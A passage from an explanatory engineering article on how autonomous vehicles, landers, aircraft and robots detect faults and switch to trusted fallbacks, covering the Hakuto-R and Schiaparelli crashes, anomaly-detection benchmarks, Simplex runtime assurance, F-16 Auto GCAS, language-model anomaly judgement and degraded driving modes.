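The software classified the jump as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's data from then on. The lander was still about 5 kilometres up when its estimated altitude reached zero. The cliff accounts for about 3 of those kilometres, and ispace did not explain the rest in its statement. The lander had slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown, and kept descending at about that speed. At 1 metre per second, descending 5 kilometres would take 83 minutes. The propellant ran out long before then, and the lander fell, hitting the surface at more than 100 metres per second.

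Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters that the rejection rule was meant to protect the control system from a sensor failure. A broken rangefinder that suddenly added 3 kilometres to its reading could have ruined a good landing, and over flat ground a jump of that size would almost certainly be a fault. The original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, was a plain with few craters. The company changed the site after the critical design review of February 2021, but its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route, so the software still treated such a jump as a fault.

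In a second contradiction, the lander kept descending after its estimated altitude reached zero, when it should have touched the ground. The public accounts contain no mention of a check for a late touchdown. Such a check could have signaled that the rangefinder might have been right, although perhaps too late to save enough fuel for a landing.

### Schiaparelli

The software on ESA's Schiaparelli, a demonstration lander for a later Mars mission, failed in a different way. It detected a contradiction and accepted the correct sensor's readings, but combined them with a wrong estimate. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the inquiry's public report, gives the sequence of events on 19 October 2016.

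| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The computer triggers the parachute |
| 14:46:03 | The front heat shield separates |
| 14:46:19 | The radar altimeter switches on |
| 14:46:46 | The software starts using the radar despite a failed consistency check |
| 14:46:49 | The back shell and parachute separate |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, at an altitude of about 3.7 km |
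| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

The parachute opened at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres an hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The capsule then swung faster than its inertial measurement unit could measure, and the unit set a flag to show that its reading had reached the maximum. While the flag was set, the navigation software calculated the capsule's attitude as if it were rotating steadily at the maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth. The estimated attitude was therefore wrong by about 165 degrees, which made the capsule appear to be almost upside down.

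How long the flag lasted mattered most. Engineers believed it would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured its duration when they accepted the unit. At 150 degrees a second, for example, 15 milliseconds of false rotation would add an error of only about 2 degrees, and an error of 165 degrees would take more than a second to build up at that rate.

The swinging soon died down, and the radar worked properly. But the radar measured distance along its own beam, so the software had to convert that distance into altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical. With an error of 165 degrees, a range of 4 kilometres becomes:

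4 × cos 165° = −3.9 kilometres

The software checked the radar's results against those of the inertial unit and correctly detected an inconsistency for more than five seconds. It then combined the conflicting data anyway, as instructed, because the lander could not land without the radar. The designers had planned for a failed check caused by a radar fault, but not for one caused by a wrong attitude estimate.

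The computer then responded correctly to an estimated altitude below ground. It released the parachute because the estimate was under the release limit. It then stopped the thrusters because their shut-off rule depended on the lander's total energy, which the large negative altitude made negative. The thrusters had fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, and the lander started surface operations while still falling.

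The inquiry recommended several simple checks. The software could have rejected a negative altitude, or a change from 3.7 kilometres to below zero within a second. The radar echoes were also evidence about the lander's attitude, since a radar pointing at the sky would not have received echoes from the ground. The inquiry also asked for back-up landing modes, because a check would have helped only if the lander had something else to try. It concluded that Schiaparelli might have been able to land using the equipment on board, for instance by using the radar to work out which way was down.

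The swinging was predictable. The project's simulator didn't model how a parachute's area pulsates at supersonic speed, but simulations run for the inquiry at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory produced many cases beyond the unit's limit. Tolker-Nielsen also notes that if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded, and nobody would have found the other weaknesses.

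### Keeping the rejected explanation alive

Hakuto-R's software rejected a correct altimeter reading and Schiaparelli's accepted a correct radar reading, but the engineers of both had decided in advance that any serious disagreement would mean a faulty sensor. Software can instead keep two explanations open, that the sensor is wrong or that its own prediction is, and use later measurements to choose between them.

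For the imaginary lander at the crater rim, a second filter would start from the rejected reading of 5,000 metres and run beside the original. Suppose that before the jump, engineers considered a broken altimeter 10,000 times as likely as an unexpected cliff. A broken altimeter is equally likely to give any value from 0 to 10,000 metres. If the cliff is real, the second filter predicts each new reading to within about 100 metres. A reading that matches its prediction is about 40 times as likely with a real cliff as with a broken altimeter. Three such readings multiply the odds of a cliff by 40³ = 64,000, which makes the cliff about six times as likely as the fault.

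This works only if a broken altimeter gives scattered values. If the fault adds a constant 3,000 metres, the readings will fit the second filter as well as readings from a real cliff would. The lander then needs independent evidence, such as a terrain map showing the crater, a different type of altimeter or the lack of a touchdown when one is expected. Hakuto-R's rangefinder readings jumped where its route crossed a crater rim, so even a coarse map might have made the jump believable.

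The lander also has to act before it knows which explanation is right. It will crash if it descends quickly and the low estimate is right, but it may run out of fuel if it descends slowly and the high reading is right. Engineers would need to calculate in advance how long the lander can wait and which explanation it should then act on. Running two filters takes more computing power than running one, and if every rejected reading starts another filter, the software needs a rule for dropping the unlikely ones.

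To make recovery possible, Carpenter and D'Souza recommend letting operators override the test that rejects measurements, restart the filter from a backup trajectory that no measurement has altered, and reset the covariance matrix without changing the current estimate. In the crater example, a reset that raised the prediction's typical error from 80 to 1,200 metres would reduce d² from 900 to 6.2, just inside the gate. The filter would then accept the reading and move its estimate up by about 2,990 metres. If the altimeter were broken, though, the same reset would make the filter accept a false reading. Because radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, operators could not have used such a command during Schiaparelli's descent.

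### Changes hidden in ordinary data

Some faults change how a machine behaves while every signal stays within its usual range. Suppose an aircraft normally rolls at twice the commanded rate, but after a fault it rolls just as fast in the opposite direction. The fault reverses the relation between command and roll rate, but if the commands are left as often as right, a chart of either signal alone still looks normal.

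Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, reserve the term "unknown unknowns" for faults of this type, which did not appear during development and change the system's dynamics without shifting the distribution of its data. The usual meaning is much broader and includes unanticipated situations that also produce unusual data. Their claim about distributions needs qualifying, because Papernotes' third-party summary, also titled *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, describes tests on each signal's marginal distribution. In the aircraft example, the joint distribution of commands and roll rates does change.

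Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks in which the training data contain conventional anomalies but none of these hidden changes. According to Papernotes, six are synthetic: two with drones, two with faults in an F8 aircraft (a stuck actuator and a slow one) and two with automated insulin delivery. The other two use real recordings, one of a blocked tube in a Medtronic drug-delivery system and one of epileptic seizures.

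SPIE-AD monitors a machine for changes in the equations that describe it. It divides the machine's signals into time windows and fits a short equation of motion to each. A neural network then refines the coefficients so that the equation reproduces the recorded signals more closely. The method scores a new window by the average inner product of its coefficients with those from normal windows, where an inner product is the sum of the products of matching coefficients. Conformal calibration on normal data sets an allowed interval for the score, and a score outside it raises an alarm.

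If this description of the score is complete, the monitor can miss a large change in the machine. Suppose every normal window has the coefficients 2 and 1, and so scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. If a fault changes the coefficients to 1 and 3, the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3, which is also 5.

Papernotes gives F1 scores for six of the eight benchmarks. An F1 score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of faults caught, and a perfect score is 100.

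| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Drone (UAVEMA) | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| Drone (UAVSimG) | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| Aircraft, stuck actuator | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| Insulin delivery (AIDCartridge) | 91.5 | 13.8 |
| Blocked tube, real data | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epileptic seizures, real data | 69.0 | 33.1 |

Banerjee and Gupta report that SPIE-AD did best on all eight benchmarks and on six other datasets, but it scored much lower on the two real recordings than on the synthetic ones. The method assumes that a short equation describes the system. It probably suits the synthetic faults well because a simulated aircraft already follows an equation. Engineers must also tune the method for each application.

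The paper's criticism of earlier research may matter more than its new detector. Many evaluations use point adjustment, which counts a whole fault as detected if the monitor flags any moment of it. Suppose a fault lasts for 100 samples, and a monitor flags only the last one and raises 10 false alarms elsewhere. It has detected 1% of the faulty samples, and 1 of its 11 alarms is correct, so its F1 score is about 2 out of 100. Point adjustment counts all 100 samples as detected, which raises the score to about 95, even though an alarm that late could come after an aircraft has crashed.

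Some researchers also use the test data to choose their alarm thresholds, which is impossible for faults that have not happened yet. Banerjee and Gupta show that with both practices, even an untrained method can match or beat leading detectors. Existing methods did much worse on the new benchmarks when evaluated without these practices.

### Surprise and urgency

A large residual shows that a prediction was wrong, but not how dangerous the situation is. In a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics*, Mao (2026) tested this on highway cut-ins, where a car moves into the gap in front of another. Mao predicted each car's position by assuming it would keep its current velocity, represented the uncertainty with a bell curve, and measured how far the actual movement departed from the prediction.

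The thesis uses four measures of surprise. Shannon surprisal is −log P(x), where P(x) is the probability density the prediction gave to the observed outcome. Residual information compares that density with that of the most likely outcome. For a bell curve, it equals d²/2 in natural-log units, so it contains the same information as the innovation test. Bayesian surprise measures how much a new observation changes the prediction. Antithesis counts a change only if it makes a previously unexpected outcome more likely.

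Mao compared three of these with time headway, the time a car would take at its current speed to cover the gap to the car in front. The results are average precisions, which show how well each measure ranked risky cut-ins above the others, with a maximum of 1.

| Measure | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Time headway | 0.982 |
| Antithesis | 0.949 |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.912 |
| Residual information | 0.781 |

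Headway and surprise mostly detected the same events. Of the 1,225 cut-ins that at least one method detected, both detected 941, only headway detected 275, and only surprise detected nine. Mao concludes that surprise can complement headway but does not capture urgency. For example, a car that signals and merges slowly into a tiny gap is dangerous even though its behavior is predictable. A sudden swerve away into an empty lane is surprising but may be harmless.

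The comparison is biased towards headway, because Mao used a 3-second headway as the boundary for critical events when labelling the cut-ins by hand. The constant-velocity model is also crude, since a driver who has begun to change lanes will not continue straight ahead. A better predictor might improve the surprise scores, but it would also make a dangerous merge less surprising whenever it predicted the merge correctly. A vehicle therefore needs a separate estimate of how much time it has left to react.

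## Switching to a trusted fallback in time

How long a vehicle can wait before reacting depends on which maneuvers it can still make. A car can wait longer on a dry road than on ice because it can brake and turn more sharply. An alarm is useless if it comes when no safe maneuver is left, so many designs pair the main controller with a simpler backup and calculate, several times a second, whether the backup could still bring the vehicle to safety.

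### A complex controller with a simple backup

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time. It performs well, but it may be a neural network or another program that nobody can fully verify. The trusted backup is a safety controller that does much less and is simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. A monitor predicts whether the machine is about to enter a state the backup couldn't handle, and a switch determines which controller's commands reach the motors and brakes.

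*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a system with a trusted fallback to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The learner can drive badly as long as the instructor always takes over in time.

Such architectures are generally called runtime assurance, and the standards body ASTM International describes them for aircraft in its standard F3269. They let engineers concentrate the proof on the small, simple parts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought that calls for heavy verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, in order to certify aircraft whose main controllers could not meet current standards on their own. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, however, that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex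 controller, and only if the backup and the switching logic run correctly.

### The switching rule

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. A state is recoverable if the backup can keep the machine in admissible states from then on. A car 10 metres from a wall and travelling towards it at 25 metres per second is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything yet, but the state isn't recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

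Let R be the set of recoverable states and Δ the time until the next check. The complex controller may stay in charge only if:

Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R

Here Reach(x, Δ) contains every state the machine could enter from its current state x before the next check. If any of these states lies outside R, the backup takes over immediately.

Suppose the machine starts in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the backup can recover. Each time the test passes, it guarantees that the machine will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. So when the test first fails, the backup can still recover.

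A braking car makes a simple example. If the car travels at speed v, takes a time t to start braking and then slows at a rate a, it needs this distance to stop:

d = v·t + v² ÷ (2a)

At 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour), the formula gives:

| Situation | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s delay, braking at 5 m/s² | 12.5 m | 62.5 m | 75 m |
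| 2 s delay, braking at 5 m/s² | 50 m | 62.5 m | 112.5 m |
| 0.5 s delay, wet road, braking at 2.5 m/s² | 12.5 m | 125 m | 137.5 m |

With dry brakes and a short delay, the car can recover as long as any stationary obstacle is more than 75 metres away. If a slow diagnosis stretches the delay to 2 seconds, the car hits a stationary obstacle 75 metres away at about 70 kilometres an hour.

The car also travels some distance between checks. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the complex controller could accelerate the car at 2 metres per second squared between checks. By the next check, the car could be 2.5 metres closer and slightly faster, so the backup has to take over at 78.6 metres. With one check per second, it has to take over at 112.4 metres.

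A wet road causes a different problem. The monitor calculates the 75 metres using a braking rate of 5. If rain has halved that rate, switching at 75 metres is far too late, and the car would still be travelling at about 64 kilometres an hour when it reached the obstacle. The same rain may also have impaired the complex controller's cameras. An unfamiliar situation can therefore make the backup necessary while also breaking the assumptions the backup depends on.

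It is better for the car to estimate the road's grip and adjust its speed to match. If designers instead put the wet figure into the formula permanently, the car would brake on every dry bend where it could see less than 137.5 metres ahead. On the wet road, a car that slows to 18 metres per second can again stop within 75 metres, but only if it detects the loss of grip before it needs the brakes.

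### Calculating what the backup can handle

For a simple backup, engineers can work out the recoverable states in advance. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* describes R as an ellipsoid, the set of states x for which xᵀPx < 1, where the matrix P depends on the backup's design. For example, a drone might have a backup that recovers whenever:

(offset from the path)² ÷ 4 + (sideways speed)² < 1

With an offset of 1 metre and a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, the sum is 0.5, so the drone is inside the set. At 1.8 metres and the same speed, the sum is 1.06, so the drone is outside. This check takes almost no computing time. But the formula gives 1.06 whether the drone is drifting away from its path or back towards it, and in the second case the backup would probably work. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*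 (2026), such precomputed checks become conservative when the underlying certificate is restrictive, which causes needless switches.

A car in traffic needs a test that accounts for other road users. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, the monitor repeatedly calculates where its own vehicle and the others could go within a short time. If its own vehicle's set of possible positions overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's set, the safety controller takes over. This takes more computing time, and the result depends on what the designers assumed about the other vehicles. For example, if they assumed that nothing on the pavement moves faster than a jogger, the predicted set will be too small for an electric scooter.

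*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the requirement to prove the backup safe in advance. In each cycle, the complex controller proposes one command, and the backup proposes a sequence of commands that would bring the machine to safety afterwards. The monitor checks the command and the sequence together. If they pass, the machine executes the command and stores the sequence, so it always has a checked way to reach safety. If the check fails or takes too long, the machine follows the sequence it stored earlier.

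This lets designers use powerful backups that are hard to verify, including neural networks. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft, and the architecture provably prevented collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. Like any proof of this type, this one applies to real aircraft only as far as they behave like the model used in the check.

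### A fast alarm and a slow judgement

Some decisions take longer than a control cycle. A drone may detect within a twentieth of a second that its landing site looks odd, but working out whether the oddity matters can take seconds. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a system for this problem called AESOP. It works as follows:

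1. In every cycle, a small language model compares a description of the scene with stored descriptions of normal operation, and raises an alarm if nothing similar is on file.
2. After an alarm, a larger language model judges whether the drone should carry on or choose one of several prepared recovery actions, such as landing in a field.
3. While the larger model is working, a planner flies the drone so that every recovery action on offer remains possible.

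The planner does this by calculating a path to each recovery area and requiring all the paths to begin with the same stretch, which lasts as long as the larger model could take to respond. In the simulations, Sinha and colleagues allowed 1.5 seconds for the response and 4 seconds for the whole plan. After an alarm, the drone followed the shared stretch and could still turn towards either a parking lot or an open field when the response came. It usually slowed down while waiting because a slower drone can reach more places.

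Sinha and colleagues proved that if a recovery path exists at the start and the answer arrives within the allowed time, the drone stays within its limits and reaches the chosen area by the end of the planning period. They assumed that the drone moves as its equations predict. The proof does not cover whether the small model will raise an alarm or whether the large one will choose well.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the AESOP planner reached the chosen recovery area every time. A planner that looked for a way out only after detecting danger reached it in 15% of cases, and one that prepared recovery plans but ignored the time needed for the judgement reached it in 23%. These percentages measure whether the drone could still carry out the decision, so a drone that flew safely to the wrong field would count as a success.

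In a separate text-based test with an air taxi, the larger models judged whether an anomaly called for a recovery action. When it reasoned step by step, GPT-4 caught 89% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly reacted to 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 caught 82% and wrongly reacted to 28%. But GPT-4 averaged 18.9 seconds in the team's timing tests, and GPT-3.5 averaged 3.1 seconds. Both times are well above the 1.5 seconds assumed in the simulation, which the team took from another group's measurements. Sinha and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in their flights with a real quadrotor. It correctly diverted the drone when another drone was on the landing box, and let it land when the only unusual object was a keyboard on the ground.

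A car moving at 25 metres per second travels 78 metres in 3.1 seconds and 472 metres in 18.9 seconds. It needs another 75 metres to stop, so waiting for the slower judgement would require more than half a kilometre of clear road. These times are for models from 2024. By 2026, Runwal and colleagues had a smaller model that answered in half a second, though with the weak accuracy described earlier. The planner works with any of these models, but with a longer wait the vehicle must drive more slowly to keep its fallback options available.

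The fast check also raises false alarms. In the text-based tests, Sinha and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of normal observations would exceed it, and a machine that slowed down each time would make poor progress. In a driving simulator, one version that compared camera images directly flagged 5% of normal scenes. When its stored images came only from routes without anomalies, it flagged 57% of normal scenes on the remaining routes, because ordinary streets missing from those images looked new.

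### Newer ways to save time

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that does most of its slow reasoning before an alarm. It uses large models to identify places to retreat to, anticipate failures and work out which areas would be dangerous. When a monitor raises an alarm, an ordinary motion planner can quickly combine these results into a path. Hodge and colleagues describe FORTRESS as treating a new fallback as safe if it is not close to a known failure state. This saves time, but the fallback may still lead into a type of failure the models did not anticipate.

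Robots that handle objects can sometimes respond to a problem without diagnosing it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements, warns that the time spent on diagnosis can itself cause a collision. One system it covers detects that the robot has physically stalled and moves it back to an earlier safe state without determining the cause. Another, RC-NF, learns from successful demonstrations how the robot and the relevant objects normally move. It raises an alarm in under 100 milliseconds, and the robot then either retraces its path or makes a new plan. Retracing suits an arm that has bumped into a shelf, but a car on a freeway can't retrace its path.

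According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), systems built on large models increasingly contain layers of safety checks but typically lack certified operating regions and verified fallbacks with formally stated switching conditions. Without a defined region in which the fallback works, nobody can calculate when the system has to switch.

### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

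The strongest field evidence for timely switching comes from fighter aircraft, with the human pilot as the complex controller. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or fixated on a target. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*).

A fatal crash in April 2018 shows how quickly a recoverable situation can become unrecoverable. Air Combat Command's *180404 ACC Creech F16 Thunderbird AIB Narrative Report* describes how an F-16 pilot of the Thunderbirds display team lost consciousness in a steep dive. When he stopped steering, the aircraft was roughly 1,070 metres above the ground and falling at 196 metres per second. According to the dive-recovery procedures, safe recovery at that angle was impossible below about 700 metres.

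(1,070 − 700) ÷ 196 = 1.9 seconds

The pilot pulled back on the stick about 5 seconds after he had stopped steering, at a height of 124 metres. The aircraft responded correctly to his commands, but it had left the recoverable set about 3 seconds earlier.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses GPS to locate the aircraft and compares its predicted path with a digital terrain map. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. The system starts this recovery at the last instant, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a joint Air Force and NASA team performed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of test flights before the Air Force introduced the system.

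The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. A rescue in July 2020 brought the Air Force Research Laboratory's count to 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later total of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, but a save is a fairly concrete event, since the flight data show an aircraft heading for the ground and then the automatic pull-up. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but a count of saves cannot confirm this estimate of its potential.

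Auto GCAS has advantages that a robotaxi lacks. The ground stays where the map shows it, the sky is usually empty, and engineers know precisely how an F-16 climbs. The success of Auto GCAS is good evidence that a simple backup can rescue a machine from a well-defined hazard, but weaker evidence that the same approach will work on a city street.

### Needless switching and switching back

A backup that takes over too early can itself cause harm. Air Combat Command requires Auto GCAS to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that took the controls during a planned low pass could endanger the aircraft. Starting the recovery at the last instant keeps these interruptions rare but leaves little room for error in the map or the aircraft's estimated position.

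*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, proposes classifying outcomes as safe successes, safe failures, unsafe successes or unsafe failures. It divides safe failures into justified interventions and unnecessary interruptions, because a robot that keeps refusing to act is safe but useless. Suppose a delivery robot completes 90 of 100 trips, 5 of them by cutting dangerously close to pedestrians, and its backup safely stops the other 10. The completion rate is 90%, but the safe-success rate is 85%. If 8 of the 10 stops were unnecessary, engineers should improve the monitor's precision as well as the robot's driving.

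Switching back to the complex controller is difficult because the problem that triggered the fallback can recur. For example, a drone's complex controller might try to land on a roof that lies just below the drone's minimum safe height. The backup takes over, climbs 1 metre and hands back control. The complex controller still has the same goal, so it descends again, and the backup takes over again. Each switch follows the switching rule, but the drone goes up and down until its battery runs low. Safety filters, which adjust individual commands and leave the complex controller in charge, can also chatter, which means they rapidly turn their corrections on and off.

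The two-limit remedy for the rain monitor also works here, but the switch to the backup must still happen at the boundary because the safety argument depends on it. Engineers can delay the return to the complex controller as long as they like, for example until the drone has been 5 metres clear for 10 seconds.

A wider gap between the limits slows the cycle but doesn't end it while the cause remains. Auto GCAS first prompts the pilot to act, takes control if there is no response, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path, according to The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022). Returning control is reasonable when the pilot has had time to recover, but a program that made a mistake will usually make it again from the same position. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore calls for normal operation to resume only after the condition has been resolved and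 an authorized person or system has renewed permission. It also calls for a limit on automatic recovery attempts. After the third failed approach, for instance, the drone could abandon the roof and fly to another site.

### Giving every alarm a deadline

An alarm without a prepared response only records that something went wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks designers to specify five things for every condition they monitor. The right-hand column shows all five for an imaginary car.

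| Requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| The assumption | The brakes can slow the car at 5 m/s² or more |
| The signal and how often it updates | Estimated road grip, ten times a second |
| The threshold | Estimated braking ability below 5 m/s² |
| The response and its deadline | Slow down, starting before the clear road ahead gets too short |
| Who confirms or resolves the event | The car slows on its own; a supervisor must approve a return to normal speed |

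The deadline follows from the stopping distance. If D is the length of road that the car can see to be clear and d is the distance it needs to stop, the time left for a decision is:

(D − d) ÷ v

At 25 metres per second with 200 metres of clear road, this gives (200 − 75) ÷ 25 = 5 seconds on a dry surface and (200 − 137.5) ÷ 25 = 2.5 seconds on a wet one. A judgement that takes 3.1 seconds would arrive in time on the dry road but too late on the wet one. Designers therefore have to choose a default action in case no answer arrives in time. Sinha and colleagues left the choice of a fallback after such a timeout to future research.

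Deadlines can't help with a hazard that the monitor doesn't cover. Auto GCAS tracks the ground but not other aircraft, although mid-air collisions cause about 24% of F-16 losses. In 2017 the Air Force Research Laboratory tested an extended version that covers both, but reported that it still lacked a suitable data link between aircraft. The engineers knew about this gap. Sinha and colleagues describe a less obvious one, in which an air taxi has measured the position of its landing pad perfectly but the building underneath is on fire. Every distance and speed is within limits, so a Simplex monitor would let the landing proceed.

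The same applies to the cars that drove past stopped school buses. A monitor that checked only for collisions would have detected plenty of room to brake and left the complex controller in charge. Engineers can add a rule for school buses once they know of the problem, and a language model may recognise some hazards that no rule covers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends watching for gradual changes, such as more frequent replanning, longer task times or a safety filter that activates more often. These can show that safety margins are shrinking even if no single event counts as a failure, though someone then has to find out why.

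## Degraded modes and safe stopping

A trusted backup may have to act for only a few seconds, as in the F-16's automatic pull-up, but a broken sensor can stay broken for the rest of the trip. The vehicle then has to determine what it can still do. If enough functions remain, it continues in a degraded mode, with fewer functions or tighter limits. Otherwise it has to stop, and some stopping places are much safer than others.

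### Working out what still works

Engineers can prepare for failures with a capability map, which lists the sensors, computers and actuators (such as brakes and steering motors) that each driving function needs. When a part fails, the software removes it from the map and checks every function that relied on it. A function becomes unavailable if nothing can replace the failed part, but if there is a weaker substitute, it can still be used with tighter limits on speed, places or manoeuvres.

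A hypothetical delivery van drives on the right-hand side of the road. A laser scanner on its right side covers the kerb and the cycle lane for 60 metres ahead and behind. If the scanner fails, a camera on the same side still covers them, but only for 20 metres in dry daylight and 10 metres in rain.

| Function | What it needs | After the scanner fails |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the lane | Front sensors, steering, brakes and either right-hand sensor | Available at a lower speed |
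| Change to a lane on the left | Both left-hand sensors | Unchanged |
| Turn right across a cycle lane | Both right-hand sensors | Lost |
| Pull over to the right-hand kerb | Either right-hand sensor | Available within limits |

To set the new speed limit, the software can require that the van be able to stop within the stretch of kerb it can see, in case a child steps out. If R is the length of that stretch, t the delay before braking and a the braking rate, the highest permitted speed is:

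v = a × (√(t² + 2R ÷ a) − t)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the van could drive at up to 80 kilometres an hour with the scanner, but only 43 with the camera alone. In rain, the camera's range is 10 metres and the wet road might halve the braking rate, which would reduce the limit to 21.

Slowing down can make some manoeuvres less safe. Suppose that pulling over takes 3 seconds and a cyclist is coming up on the right at 8 metres per second. If the van is moving at 3 metres per second, the cyclist gains 15 metres on it during the manoeuvre, which is within the camera's range. If the van has slowed to 1 metre per second, the cyclist gains 21 metres, and a cyclist who starts just outside the camera's range could reach the van before it has finished pulling over. The map therefore needs separate limits for each manoeuvre.

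It also depends on correct fault reports. A self-test easily finds a scanner that sends no data. But if a scanner sends plausible but wrong distances, the map still lists it as working and the van keeps all its permissions.

### A ladder for the delivery van

Engineers can arrange degraded modes as a ladder, with a condition for each step down. (A software agent can have one too, if each step removes some of its permissions.) The van's ladder might look like this:

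| Step | When it applies | What the van may do |
|---|---|---|
| Full service | Both right-hand sensors work | Use any street in its area at up to 50 km/h |
| Reduced service | The scanner fails in dry daylight | Finish its deliveries at up to 40 km/h, avoiding right turns across cycle lanes |
| Retreat | Rain begins as well | Drive at up to 20 km/h to the nearest safe kerb and park |
| Stop | The camera fails too | Stop in its lane, switch on the hazard lights and call for help |

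The last step leaves the van in the worst place because it can no longer check whether a cyclist is beside it, so it cannot pull over. It can park safely only while the camera still works. A cautious designer might therefore skip the second step and have the van pull over as soon as the scanner fails.

The right choice depends on how likely the second failure is. If the camera fails on its own about once in 1,000 hours, two more hours of deliveries carry a 0.2% chance of a stop in the lane. But if mud has covered the scanner, the camera beside it may fail within minutes. If the van can't distinguish these cases, it should act as if the camera may fail within minutes.

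### Four designs

*Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (Colwell, 2018), a University of Waterloo thesis, proposed that the running software keep its own copy of the ODD and narrow it as the vehicle loses capabilities. The delivery van would remove right turns across cycle lanes from its ODD, and its planner would then look for another route. The response to the same failure could also depend on where the van was. On a straight road it could carry on, but halfway through a right turn it would already be outside its new ODD and would have to react at once. Colwell implemented the approach as a proof of concept for the university's automated research vehicle.

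In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain* (2024), Mut, Sauter and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center distinguish what a car can do from what it is permitted to do, which is its operational design domain (ODD). In their example, a car's brakes can produce 3 kN of force, and its ODD covers scenarios that need up to 2 kN. If a fault reduces the maximum to 2.3 kN, the car can continue as before. If the maximum falls to 1.5 kN, the ODD has to shrink. They limit it to scenarios that need no more than 0.98 kN, which keeps about a third of the available braking force in reserve, as before the fault.

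One proposal is to reduce a car's top speed in proportion to the lost braking force. This is stricter than necessary to keep the same braking distance, according to the proposal's own formula, v² ÷ (2a). Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 6 metres per second squared and stops in 33 metres. If its braking rate halves, it can still stop in that distance from 14 metres per second. The proportional rule would limit it to 10 metres per second, from which it would stop in 17 metres.

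The car could also keep its speed and leave a larger gap to the vehicle in front, as Mut and colleagues suggest in a written summary. From 20 metres per second, the weakened car needs 67 metres to stop. If the vehicle in front can stop in 33 metres, the gap has to grow by about 33 metres. On a busy road, other drivers would soon move into that space, so a lower speed is probably easier to maintain.

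The team demonstrated the speed limit in Nocturne, a driving simulator. The car had no collisions at top speeds of 5 and 2 metres per second, but it failed to reach its goal in one of the two runs, presumably the slower one, so a safe degraded mode can still be of little use.

In the German design, a third party controls the original ODD. A third party can also restrict a whole fleet. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). The cars could still carry passengers on surface streets.

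In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) built a ladder of four modes for a parcel van: full autonomous driving, limited autonomous driving, manual driving by a remote operator, and emergency stop. An onboard monitor, called a "dependability cage", calculates a zone around the van that must stay free of obstacles. The monitor requests an emergency stop if the laser scanner finds too many points inside the zone or if the camera image is not sharp enough. The van can move itself to a more restricted mode, but only the operator can return it to full autonomy.

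The operator's choice depends on the problem. If a rubbish bin narrows the street, the operator can select limited autonomous driving, a degraded mode that reduces the required safety distance so that the van can squeeze past. This mode relies on a person to watch the van and stop it if necessary. If someone is playing with a ball in the road, the operator waits until the person leaves. If leaves cover the camera, the operator asks the delivery worker to wipe it.

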